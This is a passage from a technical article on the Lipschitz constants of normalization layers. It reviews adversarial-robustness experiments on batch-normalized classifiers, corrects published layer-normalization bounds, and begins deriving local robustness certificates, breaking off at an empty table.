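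3. Some orthogonal $W$ makes the columns of the first batch more nearly perpendicular after normalization. A random $W$ achieves this on average, so at least one must do so. Repeating the choice layer by layer eventually lifts the smallest singular value above a fixed constant.
4. The second batch remains rank-deficient, because neither an orthogonal matrix nor a rescaling of columns can raise its rank. A rank-deficient matrix is always at least as far from $X_m$ as the smallest singular value of $X_m$, so the two outputs are a fixed distance apart.

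The proof uses a $t$ that is exponentially small in $m$, so that $m$ layers are just enough. The ratio of output distance to input distance is then exponentially large.

To see the mechanism with two features, let their columns have length 1 and meet at a small angle $\varphi$, so that they span a parallelogram of area $\sin\varphi$. Rotating the features by 26.6 degrees preserves the area but gives the columns squared lengths of about 1.8 and 0.2. Dividing each column by its length then multiplies the area by $1/\sqrt{1.8\times0.2}$, or 5/3. After ten such layers, an angle of 0.001 radians grows to about 0.16, while two identical columns stay identical. A batch with identical columns and a batch with columns 0.001 radians apart can therefore start 0.0007 apart and end at least 0.11 apart.

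This example also avoids a weakness in the theorem as stated. Without epsilon, the Lipschitz constant is infinite even for one layer, so an exponential lower bound adds no information. A 45-degree rotation turns two nearly equal columns into multiples of their sum and difference, and normalization stretches the difference to length 1 however short it was. Swapping the original columns then hardly changes the input but reverses the sign of the stretched column. In the 26.6-degree example, no column is shorter than about 0.45 before normalization, so an ordinary epsilon makes little difference and the growth comes from depth.

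Soleymani and colleagues extend the proof to layers that subtract the mean and to networks with ReLUs. For the ReLU case, they set every shift to 2, which keeps all activations positive, so the ReLUs have no effect.

Theorem 4.1 shows that this growth in the Lipschitz constant can cause a classification error. It adds a linear score whose decision boundary lies halfway between the two outputs. The rank-deficient batch has a margin above a fixed constant, yet a perturbation of size at most a constant times $e^{-cm}$ changes the decision. However, the score combines all rows of the matrix, so this classifier gives one answer for a whole batch, and the perturbation can alter every input in it.

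Most perturbations have no such effect. In an experiment with two features, the constructed pairs separated exponentially with depth, but for random nearby pairs the median and 95th percentile of the ratio barely changed. Random noise is therefore unlikely to lie along the bad direction in this network. This does not improve a certificate, which has to cover the worst perturbation.

### The same network with frozen statistics

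The proof needs column lengths that the network recomputes for each batch. With running statistics, normalization multiplies the features by a fixed diagonal matrix $D_k$, and a network with linear activations becomes a single affine map:

$$x\mapsto xM+b,\qquad M=W_1D_1W_2D_2\cdots W_mD_m .$$

A perturbation $\delta$ now changes the output by $\delta M$ for every input, regardless of whether it raises the rank of the batch. The argument of Theorem 2.3 therefore no longer applies, and the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of $M$.

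That norm can still be large. Suppose that the two features in the example were equal in all the training data, so the network stored the column lengths $\sqrt{1.8}$ and $\sqrt{0.2}$ at every layer. Each frozen layer then multiplies its input by

$$WD=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&-1\\1/3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix leaves the direction $(1,1)$ unchanged and multiplies the direction $(1,3)$ by 5/3. Ten layers stretch a perturbation along $(1,-1)$ about 368 times. Each layer has a joint norm of about 2.24, so the product bound is higher, at 3,125. Anyone auditing the network would see this sensitivity in the stored parameters.

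The growth stops if the training data vary even slightly in the thin direction. Early layers enlarge that variation to ordinary size, so later layers store ordinary column lengths. If the network freezes the statistics of the batch whose columns met at 0.001 radians, then $X_0M=X_m$, so the norm of $M$ is at most the norm of $X_m$ divided by the smallest singular value of $X_0$. In this example, that bound is about 2,000 at any depth because it depends on how thin the data are.

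### The noise experiments on trained classifiers

Soleymani and colleagues also tested a ResNet-56 pretrained on CIFAR-10. They added four kinds of noise with equal energy before clipping to the valid pixel range. One kind was independent noise in every pixel, two were patterns that repeated along rows or columns, and the fourth changed only the singular values of the image's pixel matrix. The fourth kind reduced accuracy, confidence and margins much less than the other three. They interpret this as support for the rank mechanism.

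The paper does not state whether the ResNet-56 used running or batch statistics. Pretrained classifiers normally use running statistics during evaluation, in which case the theorem does not apply to this network. If the network used batch statistics, the noise also changed those statistics.

The theorem and the experiment also use different matrices. Each row of the theorem's matrix is a separate input, so perturbing one image changes one row. The experiment is about the rank of a single image viewed as a grid of pixels. A batch can have full rank even if every image in it has low rank as a grid.

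The harm did not follow rank closely either. Row and column noise often left the rank measures unchanged or lowered them, but still caused early losses of accuracy. The ResNet-56 result shows only that this classifier tolerated noise made from an image's own singular directions better than other noise of equal energy. A plain network might do the same, but the paper does not include a plain version of the ResNet-56 for comparison.

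For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the paper compares matched small networks with and without batch normalization. Those with it often stayed accurate under slight noise but lost accuracy more abruptly than the others as the noise increased. This is better evidence that the layer affects robustness to noise, though it doesn't show that the rank mechanism is the cause.

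### Accuracy under attack after ordinary training

Comparing trained networks tests more directly whether batch normalization increases sensitivity in practice. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared networks trained with and without batch normalization, measuring their accuracy on unaltered images, under Gaussian noise of variance 1/4, and under a 20-step PGD attack. They scaled the data to unit variance and let the attack change each input value by at most 0.03, or 0.01 on ImageNet. For ImageNet, they used publicly available pretrained networks and counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five predictions.

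| Data and network | Batch normalization | Unaltered | Noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | no | 92.6% | 83.6% | 27.1% |
| SVHN, VGG8 | yes | 94.5% | 78.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | no | 87.9% | 79% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | yes | 88.7% | 73% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | one layer only | 94.6% | 69% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | throughout | 95.9% | 58% | 14.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | no | 90.4% | 60.7% | 32.8% |
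| ImageNet, VGG-16 | yes | 91.5% | 65.4% | 22.0% |

In every pair, batch normalization raised accuracy on unaltered images and lowered it under attack. The results for noise were less consistent. On ImageNet, the normalized VGG-16 was more robust to noise. VGG networks suit this test because they were developed without batch normalization. The WideResNet comparison is less controlled because the version with one remaining batch normalization layer also used a different initialization.

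Adding batch normalization to one layer of a network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST, left ordinary accuracy near 98% but reduced accuracy under attack from 66.7% to 22.9%. Weight decay improved accuracy under attack for both versions. On images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, it was 87.9% with weight decay for the plain network and 66.2% for the normalized one. Batch normalization cancels the effect of the size of the weights before it, so weight decay constrains the normalized network less.

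Galloway and colleagues caution that their tests are not a formal security evaluation. A weak attack might fail on the plain networks because their gradients are uninformative, which would make them look more robust than they are. Two checks provide evidence against a large error of this kind. A weaker attack on the SVHN networks produced the same 17-point gap. Doubling the number of attack steps against a normalized VGG16 on CIFAR-10 lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points, although this check did not include a plain network.

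A third check, which attacked one ImageNet network with adversarial images made for another, is less convincing. The plain VGG-11 had 58.8% accuracy on images made for the normalized VGG-11, while the normalized network had 42.4% on images made for the plain one. Galloway and colleagues conclude that misleading gradients do not explain their result. But the images made for the normalized VGG-11 were also less effective against every deeper VGG network, normalized or not, so the difference in accuracy may come from the images. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, likewise link batch normalization to adversarial examples that transfer less well.

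Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack at the same radius, because no valid certificate can cover an image that an attack has caused the network to misclassify. In a second SVHN test, the attack could move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.66, and accuracy fell to 22.0% for the plain VGG8 and 1.6% for the normalized one. These figures are upper limits on certified accuracy at that radius, whatever certification method is used. The plain network's actual certified accuracy could still be zero, since the study did not compute any Lipschitz bounds.

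Lower accuracy under attack does not prove a higher Lipschitz constant either, because a network also becomes easier to attack if its margins shrink while its constant stays the same. Benz and colleagues explain the vulnerability through non-robust features, patterns that predict the class in ordinary images but that a slight perturbation can alter. *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* instead points to the running statistics. It reports that adversarial inputs shift the distribution of the layer's outputs, so the stored statistics no longer fit. The accuracies that Galloway and colleagues report are compatible with either explanation.

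### Networks trained on adversarial examples

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) weighted the losses on clean and attacked images equally and let the attack change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on the 256-level scale. On ImageNet, a batch-normalized ResNet-50 trained this way reached 59.28% accuracy on clean images and 13.57% under PGD attack. NoFrost, their method without batch normalization, reached 74.06% and 23.56%.

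They attribute the improvement to the statistics. Clean and attacked images produce different means and variances inside the network, but batch normalization uses one set of running statistics for both. They trained one ResNet-26 on clean images and another on attacked ones, and found clearly different running means and variances in the layer they plotted. An earlier remedy uses a separate batch normalization layer for each kind of image, but at inference there is no way to know which kind the network is receiving.

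NoFrost was also more robust than that remedy, at nearly equal clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 11.96 points higher under APGD-CE, a stronger variant of PGD, and 0.42 points higher on clean images.

The experiment changes more than one component, though. NoFrost uses a normalizer-free ResNet, which standardizes the weights of every filter to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. This limits how much each filter can amplify its input, which could account for some of the added robustness. When Wang and colleagues replaced batch normalization with instance normalization, which does not share statistics between images, the benefit was small. Mixed statistics may therefore explain only part of the gain. Wang and colleagues also report a smoother model and larger decision margins, but they measure robustness with attacks and give no certified radii.

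Other work keeps batch normalization but changes how its parameters are trained. Zeise and Vlaar (2025), in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, apply adversarial training to only part of the network and compare strategies for optimizing the batch normalization layers. Vlaar notes that these layers typically hold less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters. *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (2022) examines how far the batch normalization layers alone can make fragile features robust, compared with random features. Soleymani and colleagues cite Zeise and Vlaar as evidence of the vulnerability that their own theorem helps to explain. But studies of how to train these layers cannot show whether a network would be less sensitive without them.

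## Layer normalization near zero variance

Layer normalization amplifies a perturbation more as the features of its input get closer to equal, and this amplification has no upper limit without epsilon. Adding epsilon makes the layer's Lipschitz constant finite, but for unit gains it is still 316 at an epsilon of $10^{-5}$ and one million at $10^{-12}$.

### The Jacobian and its singular values

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The Jacobian's spectral norm at an input is the largest factor by which the layer stretches a very small change to that input. For a layer that is differentiable everywhere, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest upper bound on this norm over all inputs.

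Let the input $x$ have $d$ features with mean $\mu$, and let every gain be 1 and every shift 0. Write $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of ones and $y=x-\mu\mathbf 1$ for the centred input. The variance is $v=\|y\|^2/d$, and the output is $y/s$, where $s=\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}$.

Centring is multiplication by the matrix $P=I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$. According to *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023), one of its singular values is 0 and all the others are 1. Centring removes the part of a perturbation that shifts all features equally and leaves the rest unchanged.

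The division adds a second term. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes $y$ by $P\delta$ and changes $s$ by $y^\top\delta/(ds)$, so by the quotient rule the output changes by $P\delta/s-y\,(y^\top\delta)/(ds^3)$. The Jacobian is therefore

$$J=\frac1s\left(P-\frac{y\,y^\top}{d\,s^2}\right),$$

the formula that *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) also derives. Its singular values follow from applying it to three kinds of direction:

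- Along $\mathbf 1$ the singular value is 0, because adding the same number to every feature does not change the output.
- Along $y$ it is $\varepsilon/s^3$. Since $y\,y^\top y=dv\,y$, the result is $Jy=\tfrac1s\big(1-\tfrac{v}{s^2}\big)y=\tfrac{\varepsilon}{s^3}\,y$.
- In every direction perpendicular to both $\mathbf 1$ and $y$ it is $1/s$.

For the vector (1, 1, 3, 3), which has variance 1, and an epsilon of $10^{-5}$, a step of length 0.01 along the centred input (−1, −1, 1, 1) changes the output of layer normalization by about $10^{-7}$, while a step of the same length along (1, −1, 0, 0) changes it by 0.01.

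The singular value along $y$ is small because rescaling an input hardly affects the output. *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* (2026) shows that with epsilon, multiplying an input by any factor above 1 moves the output by at most $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon/(2v)$ for unit gains. For 768 features with variance 1 and an epsilon of $10^{-5}$, this bound is 0.00014, compared with an output length of 27.7.

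With three or more features, some direction is always perpendicular to both $\mathbf 1$ and $y$, so the spectral norm of the Jacobian is exactly $1/s$. With two features there is no such direction, and the norm is $\varepsilon/s^3$. A batch-normalized channel with unit gain also has scale factor $1/s$, except that its variance comes from the training data instead of the current input.

How much layer normalization amplifies a small perturbation depends on the variance of the input, not its Euclidean length. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of (100, 100, 100), a long vector with zero variance, where only epsilon limits the amplification. The much shorter vector (1, −1, 0) has variance 2/3, so the layer stretches a small perturbation there by a factor of at most about 1.22. A transformer normalizes each token's vector separately, so the token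 with the smallest variance determines the norm of the layer's Jacobian for the whole sequence.

### The failure without epsilon

Consider the two inputs $(1,1,1)+t(1,-1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)-t(1,-1,0)$ for a positive number $t$. They lie $2t\sqrt2$ apart. Their centred versions are $\pm t(1,-1,0)$, both with standard deviation $t\sqrt{2/3}$, so without epsilon the outputs are

$$\pm\sqrt{3/2}\;(1,-1,0).$$

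Because $t$ cancels, the outputs stay $2\sqrt3$ apart however close the inputs are. The ratio of output distance to input distance is $\sqrt{3/2}/t$, or about $1.22/t$. This ratio grows without bound as $t$ approaches zero, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. At (1, 1, 1), the formula divides zero by zero. No output assigned there would make the function continuous, because the outputs on either side do not approach each other.

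With epsilon, the ratio for the same pair is $1/\sqrt{2t^2/3+\varepsilon}$:

| $t$ | No epsilon | Epsilon $10^{-12}$ | Epsilon $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 0.01 | 122 | 122 | 114 |
| 0.001 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 306 |
| 0.000001 | 1,220,000 | 775,000 | 316 |

Some theoretical work uses this amplification on purpose. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights. One compares two numbers by subtracting them and using layer normalization to enlarge the difference. A feedforward layer first clips every feature to either $c$ or $-c$, for a small number $c$. If the clipped features have mean zero, their standard deviation is $c$, and layer normalization without epsilon turns them into 1 and −1.

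With epsilon included, the result is $\pm c/\sqrt{c^2+\varepsilon}$. When $c = 0.001$, its magnitude is 0.30 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and almost exactly 1 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$. A network can therefore use layer normalization to amplify differences as small as roughly $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The network's task may require this amplification, as with the batch normalization channel that isolates a faint feature.

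Yang and colleagues also cite Hahn's result that if all the operations a transformer applies to single tokens are Lipschitz and its position embeddings are bounded, changing one symbol in an input of length $n$ changes any output activation by at most a constant times $1/n$. Layer normalization without epsilon is not Lipschitz, so transformer constructions that use it may escape this limit.

### The global constant with epsilon

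When $\varepsilon$ is positive, $s$ is at least $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the Jacobian's norm is at most $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. At a constant input, $y$ is zero and the Jacobian is $P/\sqrt\varepsilon$, whose norm equals this bound. With unit gains, the layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

Gains multiply the Jacobian from the left by the diagonal matrix $\Gamma=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$. At every input, $J$ and $P$ share the same singular directions, and none of the singular values of $J$ exceeds the matching one of $P/\sqrt\varepsilon$. Constant inputs are therefore still the worst case, and

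$$\mathrm{Lip}(\mathrm{LN})=\frac{\|\Gamma P\|_2}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\;\le\;\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

The two sides are equal if at least two gains share the largest absolute value. Otherwise they differ by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{1-1/d}$, which is a difference of less than 0.1% for 768 features. The bound on the right is therefore accurate enough for practical use.

Epsilon differs greatly between models. Among language models, GPT-2 uses $10^{-5}$ and BERT uses $10^{-12}$, so with equal gains BERT's layers have a Lipschitz constant about 3,000 times as large. An auditor should read the value from the model's configuration.

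Yang and colleagues note that the original transformer normalizes after each attention and feedforward sublayer, after adding the sublayer's output to its input. Twelve transformer layers therefore contain 24 normalizations in a chain. With unit gains, their Lipschitz constants alone multiply to $10^{60}$ at an epsilon of $10^{-5}$ and to $10^{144}$ at $10^{-12}$. The newer arrangement normalizes at the start of each residual branch, so the shortcut avoids normalization, but each branch's constant still includes the factor $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

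The global Lipschitz constant describes only tiny perturbations around nearly constant inputs. With unit gains and zero shifts, the output of layer normalization is always shorter than $\sqrt d$, so any two outputs differ by less than $2\sqrt d$, which is 55.4 for 768 features. At an epsilon of $10^{-5}$, the constant is 316, but any perturbation longer than 0.175 changes the output by less than 316 times its length. At an epsilon of $10^{-12}$, the constant is one million, and no perturbation longer than 0.000055 can reach that factor.

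Raising epsilon lowers the Lipschitz constant and has little effect on inputs of ordinary variance. Increasing it from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-5}$ shrinks the output by five parts in a million at an input variance of 1, but by 5% at a variance of $10^{-4}$. The altered network needs its own accuracy test, as it does after a change to epsilon in batch normalization.

### Why published statements disagree

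Some publications describe layer normalization as not Lipschitz, and others give Lipschitz constants that differ by a factor of several hundred. Most of the disagreement comes from whether and where the formula adds epsilon, and which norm it uses.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, state that layer normalization is not Lipschitz continuous. This is correct for their formula, which divides by the standard deviation alone, but not for a layer with epsilon, whose Jacobian at a constant input is large but finite. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, make the same statement about the formula without epsilon, then add epsilon and obtain the finite bound $d\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

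The factor $d$ appears because this bound is for the infinity-norm, which measures a vector by its largest absolute entry. The proof closely follows an earlier one by Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, whose bound is

$$\frac{d^2-2}{d}\cdot\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

Kim and colleagues describe this bound as loose. They bound the absolute row sums of the centring matrix $P$ and of the matrix $yy^\top/(dv)$ separately. For the second matrix, they prove an upper bound of $d-2$ and conjecture that the true maximum is $2(d-1)/d$, slightly below 2.

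The conjecture is false. A counterexample has 101 features, with centred values of 1 for the first, 0.1 for 45 others and −0.1 for the remaining 55. These values sum to zero, and the absolute values in the first row of the matrix sum to $(1+4.5+5.5)/2=5.5$.

The Euclidean result gives a better bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each absolute row sum of a matrix with $d$ columns is at most $\sqrt d$ times the matrix's spectral norm, so the infinity-norm constant is at most $\sqrt d\,\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\varepsilon$. With 512 features, unit gains and an epsilon of $10^{-5}$, the bound is 7,155 instead of about 162,000.

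Some growth with $\sqrt d$ is unavoidable in the infinity-norm bound. With 10,001 features, one large centred value and 10,000 small ones a hundredth of its size can produce a row sum of $19.6/\sqrt\varepsilon$ when the variance is $2\varepsilon$. The largest row sum at a constant input is only $2/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so constant inputs, which are the worst case for the Euclidean norm, are not the worst case for the infinity-norm.

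A product bound must use the same norm for every layer. In their bound for a whole transformer layer, Ye and colleagues multiply the infinity-norm constant of layer normalization by the spectral norms of weight matrices, which are Euclidean constants. The factor for layer normalization is still large enough, because its Euclidean constant is lower than its infinity-norm constant, but it is $d$ times larger than necessary.

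For the Euclidean norm, Than proves that the Jacobian's norm is at most $1/\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}$ with unit gains, and exactly that at every input with three or more features. Than then takes the minimum of $\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}$ over all inputs. Constant vectors have zero variance, so the minimum is $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the resulting bound, $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, is the exact Lipschitz constant. The minimum can be larger only if the inputs are restricted.

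*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) multiplies the bound at each input by a factor of $1+\varepsilon/(v+\varepsilon)$. This doubles the bound at a constant input and has little effect when the variance $v$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$. The factor is unnecessary. The proof splits the Jacobian into two parts and adds their norms, but the parts act on perpendicular directions, so the norm of the Jacobian is the larger of the two norms.

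*Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) gives a bound with an extra factor of $\sqrt d$, even though it uses the Euclidean norm. The factor appears because the paper's formula adds $\varepsilon$ to the squared length of the centred input, $\|y\|^2$, instead of to the variance, which is equivalent to adding $\varepsilon/d$ to the variance. The bound is correct for a layer defined this way but too large for the usual layer.

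The table gives each work's global bound when the largest gain is 1, with its value for 512 features and an epsilon of $10^{-5}$:

| Work | Norm | Global bound | Value | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Euclidean | none, since epsilon is absent | infinite | correct without epsilon |
| Kim and colleagues | infinity | $(d^2-2)/(d\sqrt\varepsilon)$ | 162,000 | at least 22 times too large |
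| Ye and colleagues | infinity | $d/\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 162,000 | at least 22 times too large |
| Than | Euclidean | $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 316 | exact |
| *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* | Euclidean | $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 316 | exact for equal gains |
| *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* | Euclidean | $2/\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 632 | twice too large |
| *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* | Euclidean | $\sqrt d/\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 7,155 | exact only if epsilon is added to $\lVert y\rVert^2$ |

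For a Euclidean certificate with the usual placement of epsilon, the value to use is $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

### RMS and group normalization

RMS normalization does not subtract the mean, so what matters is the length of the input and not its variance. With $r=\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d+\varepsilon}$ and unit gains, the Jacobian is

$$\frac1r\left(I-\frac{x\,x^\top}{d\,r^2}\right).$$

Before gains are applied, the Jacobian has singular values $\varepsilon/r^3$ along $x$ and $1/r$ in directions orthogonal to $x$. Its norm is largest at the zero vector, where the Jacobian with gains is $\Gamma/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\varepsilon$ for any gains. Without epsilon there is no finite constant, because two inputs of length $t$ in opposite directions are $2t$ apart, but their normalized outputs are $2\sqrt d$ apart however small $t$ is.

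At (100, 100, 100), RMS normalization scales a small perturbation by a factor of at most 0.01, whereas layer normalization with an epsilon of $10^{-5}$ can scale it by about 316. An input's mean square is its variance plus the square of its mean, so with equal epsilon, unit gains and at least three features, RMS normalization is never more sensitive than layer normalization at the same input. Both have the same global Lipschitz constant, which layer normalization reaches at every constant vector and RMS normalization reaches only at the zero vector.

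*Chaos in reason* (2026), which studies how small changes grow as a language model reasons, derives the Jacobian of RMS normalization without epsilon. It points out that the division counteracts earlier expansion, because a layer that enlarges the input makes the next normalization divide by a larger number. The same division enlarges perturbations when earlier layers have shrunk the input, and without epsilon this enlargement is unbounded.

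*Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) includes $\varepsilon$ and shows that the Lipschitz constant is finite, but its estimate is loose. It bounds the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which at the zero vector is $\sqrt d$ times the spectral norm. It also uses $\varepsilon$ as the lower limit of the denominator, although the actual limit is $\sqrt\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, this gives a factor of 100,000 instead of 316.

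Group normalization applies the layer normalization formula to each group separately. A perturbation in one group does not affect the output of another, so the Jacobian is block diagonal and its norm is the largest of the blocks' norms. The global constant is again at most $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\varepsilon$. Instead, Than adds the groups' constants, which is valid but makes the bound 32 times too large for a layer with 32 groups.

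Normalizing over smaller groups gives more inputs zero variance in at least one group. Layer normalization computes a variance of 1 for the vector (1, 1, 3, 3), so its Jacobian has norm 1 there. Group normalization with the groups (1, 1) and (3, 3) computes zero variance in both, so it returns zeros and, at an epsilon of $10^{-5}$, stretches some small perturbations by a factor of 316.

### Which parts can fold into other layers

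Layer normalization as a whole cannot be folded into an adjacent linear layer, because it is not an affine map. If it computed $Ax+b$ for all inputs, its outputs for $x$ and $2x$ would differ by $Ax$. Without epsilon, those two outputs are equal for every input with non-zero variance, so $A$ would have to be zero and the layer would ignore its input. With epsilon, the outputs are not exactly equal, but the Jacobian still changes with the input, while the Jacobian of an affine map is constant.

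The gain and shift can still fold into an affine layer that follows directly. If $z=y/s$ is the normalized vector and the next layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$, then

$$W(\Gamma z+\beta)+b=(W\Gamma)\,z+(W\beta+b).$$

Only the division by $s$ remains outside the folded matrix. The Lipschitz constant of the two layers together is exactly $\|W\Gamma P\|_2/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which never exceeds the product of their separate constants and can be much smaller. For example, if $\Gamma$ is the identity and $W$ adds up all the features, the combined constant is zero, because the normalized features sum to zero.

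An engineer can fold centring into a preceding affine layer by replacing $W$ with $PW$ and $b$ with $Pb$, where $P$ is the centring matrix. This leaves RMS normalization. If the input is the sum of a shortcut and a branch, the engineer has to centre both.

Constraining the weights before layer normalization lowers the global bound, unlike with batch normalization, because layer normalization has no running variance that can adapt to smaller weights. Dividing $W$ and $b$ by 10 has the same effect on the function as multiplying epsilon by 100. With unit gains, the bound $\|PW\|_2/\sqrt\varepsilon$ for the two layers therefore falls tenfold. But as long as an input's variance remains far above epsilon, the output and the local sensitivity hardly change, so a lower global bound does not mean the network is more stable on ordinary data.

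### How close trained networks come to zero variance

Little direct evidence exists on how often activations in trained transformers come near zero variance. Several theoretical works make an assumption about it instead. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* assumes that epsilon is usually much smaller than the variance. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) first requires the input of every normalization layer to stay a fixed distance from zero, then shows that epsilon makes this requirement unnecessary.

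Qi and colleagues report that a single layer normalization can destabilize training unless the learning rate starts low and rises gradually, which they attribute to inputs with zero variance. Their replacement, CenterNorm, centres inputs without dividing by a standard deviation, and they trained transformers with it without the gradual start. However, they also changed the attention, the residual connections and the initialization, so the stable training is at most indirect evidence that small variances caused the original problem.

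*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* measures how layer normalization affects a full pre-norm transformer block, using the largest singular value of the Jacobian of the block's residual branch. Because layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of a token's features, the branch's local Lipschitz constant is inversely proportional to that standard deviation. The paper also notes that the overall norm of the activations is only a rough guide, because one token in a sequence can have a much smaller variance than the rest.

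Wide layers are unlikely to reach zero variance by chance. If 768 features were independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the variance within one vector would typically differ from 1 by about 5%. A variance near epsilon would need a systematic cause, such as earlier layers that make all the features small or nearly equal.

Such a cause is easier to find in image networks with small groups. Instance normalization computes a variance for each channel of each image, so a channel that is zero at every position has exactly zero variance. The MobileNetV1 layer with six all-zero channels shows that trained networks can contain such channels. That network used batch normalization, but instance normalization would be at its most sensitive on each of those channels.

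An engineer can measure the variances by running the trained network on a dataset and recording the smallest variance at each normalization layer. If the smallest is 0.01 and epsilon is $10^{-5}$, the layer stretches small perturbations of the recorded inputs by at most 10 times its largest gain, compared with 316 times in the global bound. A certificate can use a smaller factor like this only with a proof that the variance stays high enough under every perturbation the certificate covers.

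## Certifying a network that keeps layer normalization

A certificate for one input only has to cover perturbations around that input. If the features entering layer normalization have a large enough variance at that input, no small perturbation can bring it near zero. The layer's amplification then stays far below its global Lipschitz constant, which is $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ for unit gains.

### A variance bound around one input

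Suppose an input $x_0$ to layer normalization has $d$ features with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and a perturbation $\delta$ has length at most $r$. With $P$ as the centring matrix, $\sigma_0=\|Px_0\|/\sqrt d$. Centring never lengthens a vector, so the triangle inequality gives

$$\sigma(x_0+\delta)=\frac{\|Px_0+P\delta\|}{\sqrt d}\;\ge\;\frac{\|Px_0\|-\|P\delta\|}{\sqrt d}\;\ge\;\sigma_0-\frac{r}{\sqrt d}.$$

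For unit gains, the norm of the layer's Jacobian at an input with standard deviation $\sigma$ is at most $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$. A ball contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the largest Jacobian norm inside it bounds the layer's Lipschitz constant there:

$$L(r)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(0,\;\sigma_0-r/\sqrt d)^2+\varepsilon}} .$$

Other gains multiply this bound by at most $\max_i|\gamma_i|$.

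With $d=768$ features, a standard deviation of $\sigma_0=0.5$ and an epsilon of $10^{-5}$, a perturbation of length $r=1$ can lower the standard deviation only to 0.464, so the local constant is at most 2.16, compared with a global constant of 316. The local constant rises to 7.2 for $r=10$ and 32 for $r=13$. At $r=\sqrt d\,\sigma_0$, about 13.9, a perturbation can make all the features equal, and the local constant reaches 316. A better proof could not lower these values, because a perturbation pointing directly against the centred input reduces the standard deviation by the full $r/\sqrt d$.

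If the perturbation is instead bounded by $a$ in the infinity-norm, each feature can move by at most $a$. The perturbation's Euclidean length is then at most $a\sqrt d$, so the standard deviation falls by at most $a$.

### Measuring the change from the original output

$L(r)$ bounds the difference between the outputs of any two inputs in the ball. A certificate needs less, because it only compares perturbed outputs with the output for $x_0$. Let $y_0$ and $y$ be the centred inputs before and after the perturbation, and $s_0$ and $s$ the numbers that layer normalization divides them by. Then

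$$\frac{y}{s}-\frac{y_0}{s_0}=\frac{y-y_0}{s_0}+\frac{y}{s}\cdot\frac{s_0-s}{s_0}.$$

The length of $(y-y_0)/s_0$ is at most $r/s_0$. The other term has the same limit, since $y/s$ is shorter than $\sqrt d$ and $s$ changes by at most $r/\sqrt d$. For unit gains, the output therefore moves by at most $2r/s_0$, however large $r$ is. Two outputs can also never be more than $2\sqrt d$ apart, so

$$\text{change in output}\;\le\;\min\!\left(L(r)\,r,\;\frac{2r}{s_0},\;2\sqrt d\right).$$

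In the example, $2/s_0$ is 4. The local constant $L(r)$ gives the smaller bound up to $r=6.9$, and $2r/s_0$ is smaller beyond that. At $r=13$, layer normalization increases the distance between the original input and a perturbed one by a factor of at most 4, although it might move two nearby perturbed inputs apart by a factor of 32. If the variance of the original input is close to zero, $2/s_0$ is large and neither bound is useful.

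### Why the bound weakens with depth

The length $r$ in these formulas is the length of the perturbation when it reaches the normalization layer, after earlier layers have amplified it. Consider a chain of six affine layers with spectral norm 2, each followed by layer normalization with 768 features and unit gains. On the original input, the features entering every normalization layer have standard deviation 0.5. For an input perturbation of length 0.01, the bounds are:

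| Normalization layer | Perturbation arriving | Lowest standard deviation | $L(r)$ | Largest change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
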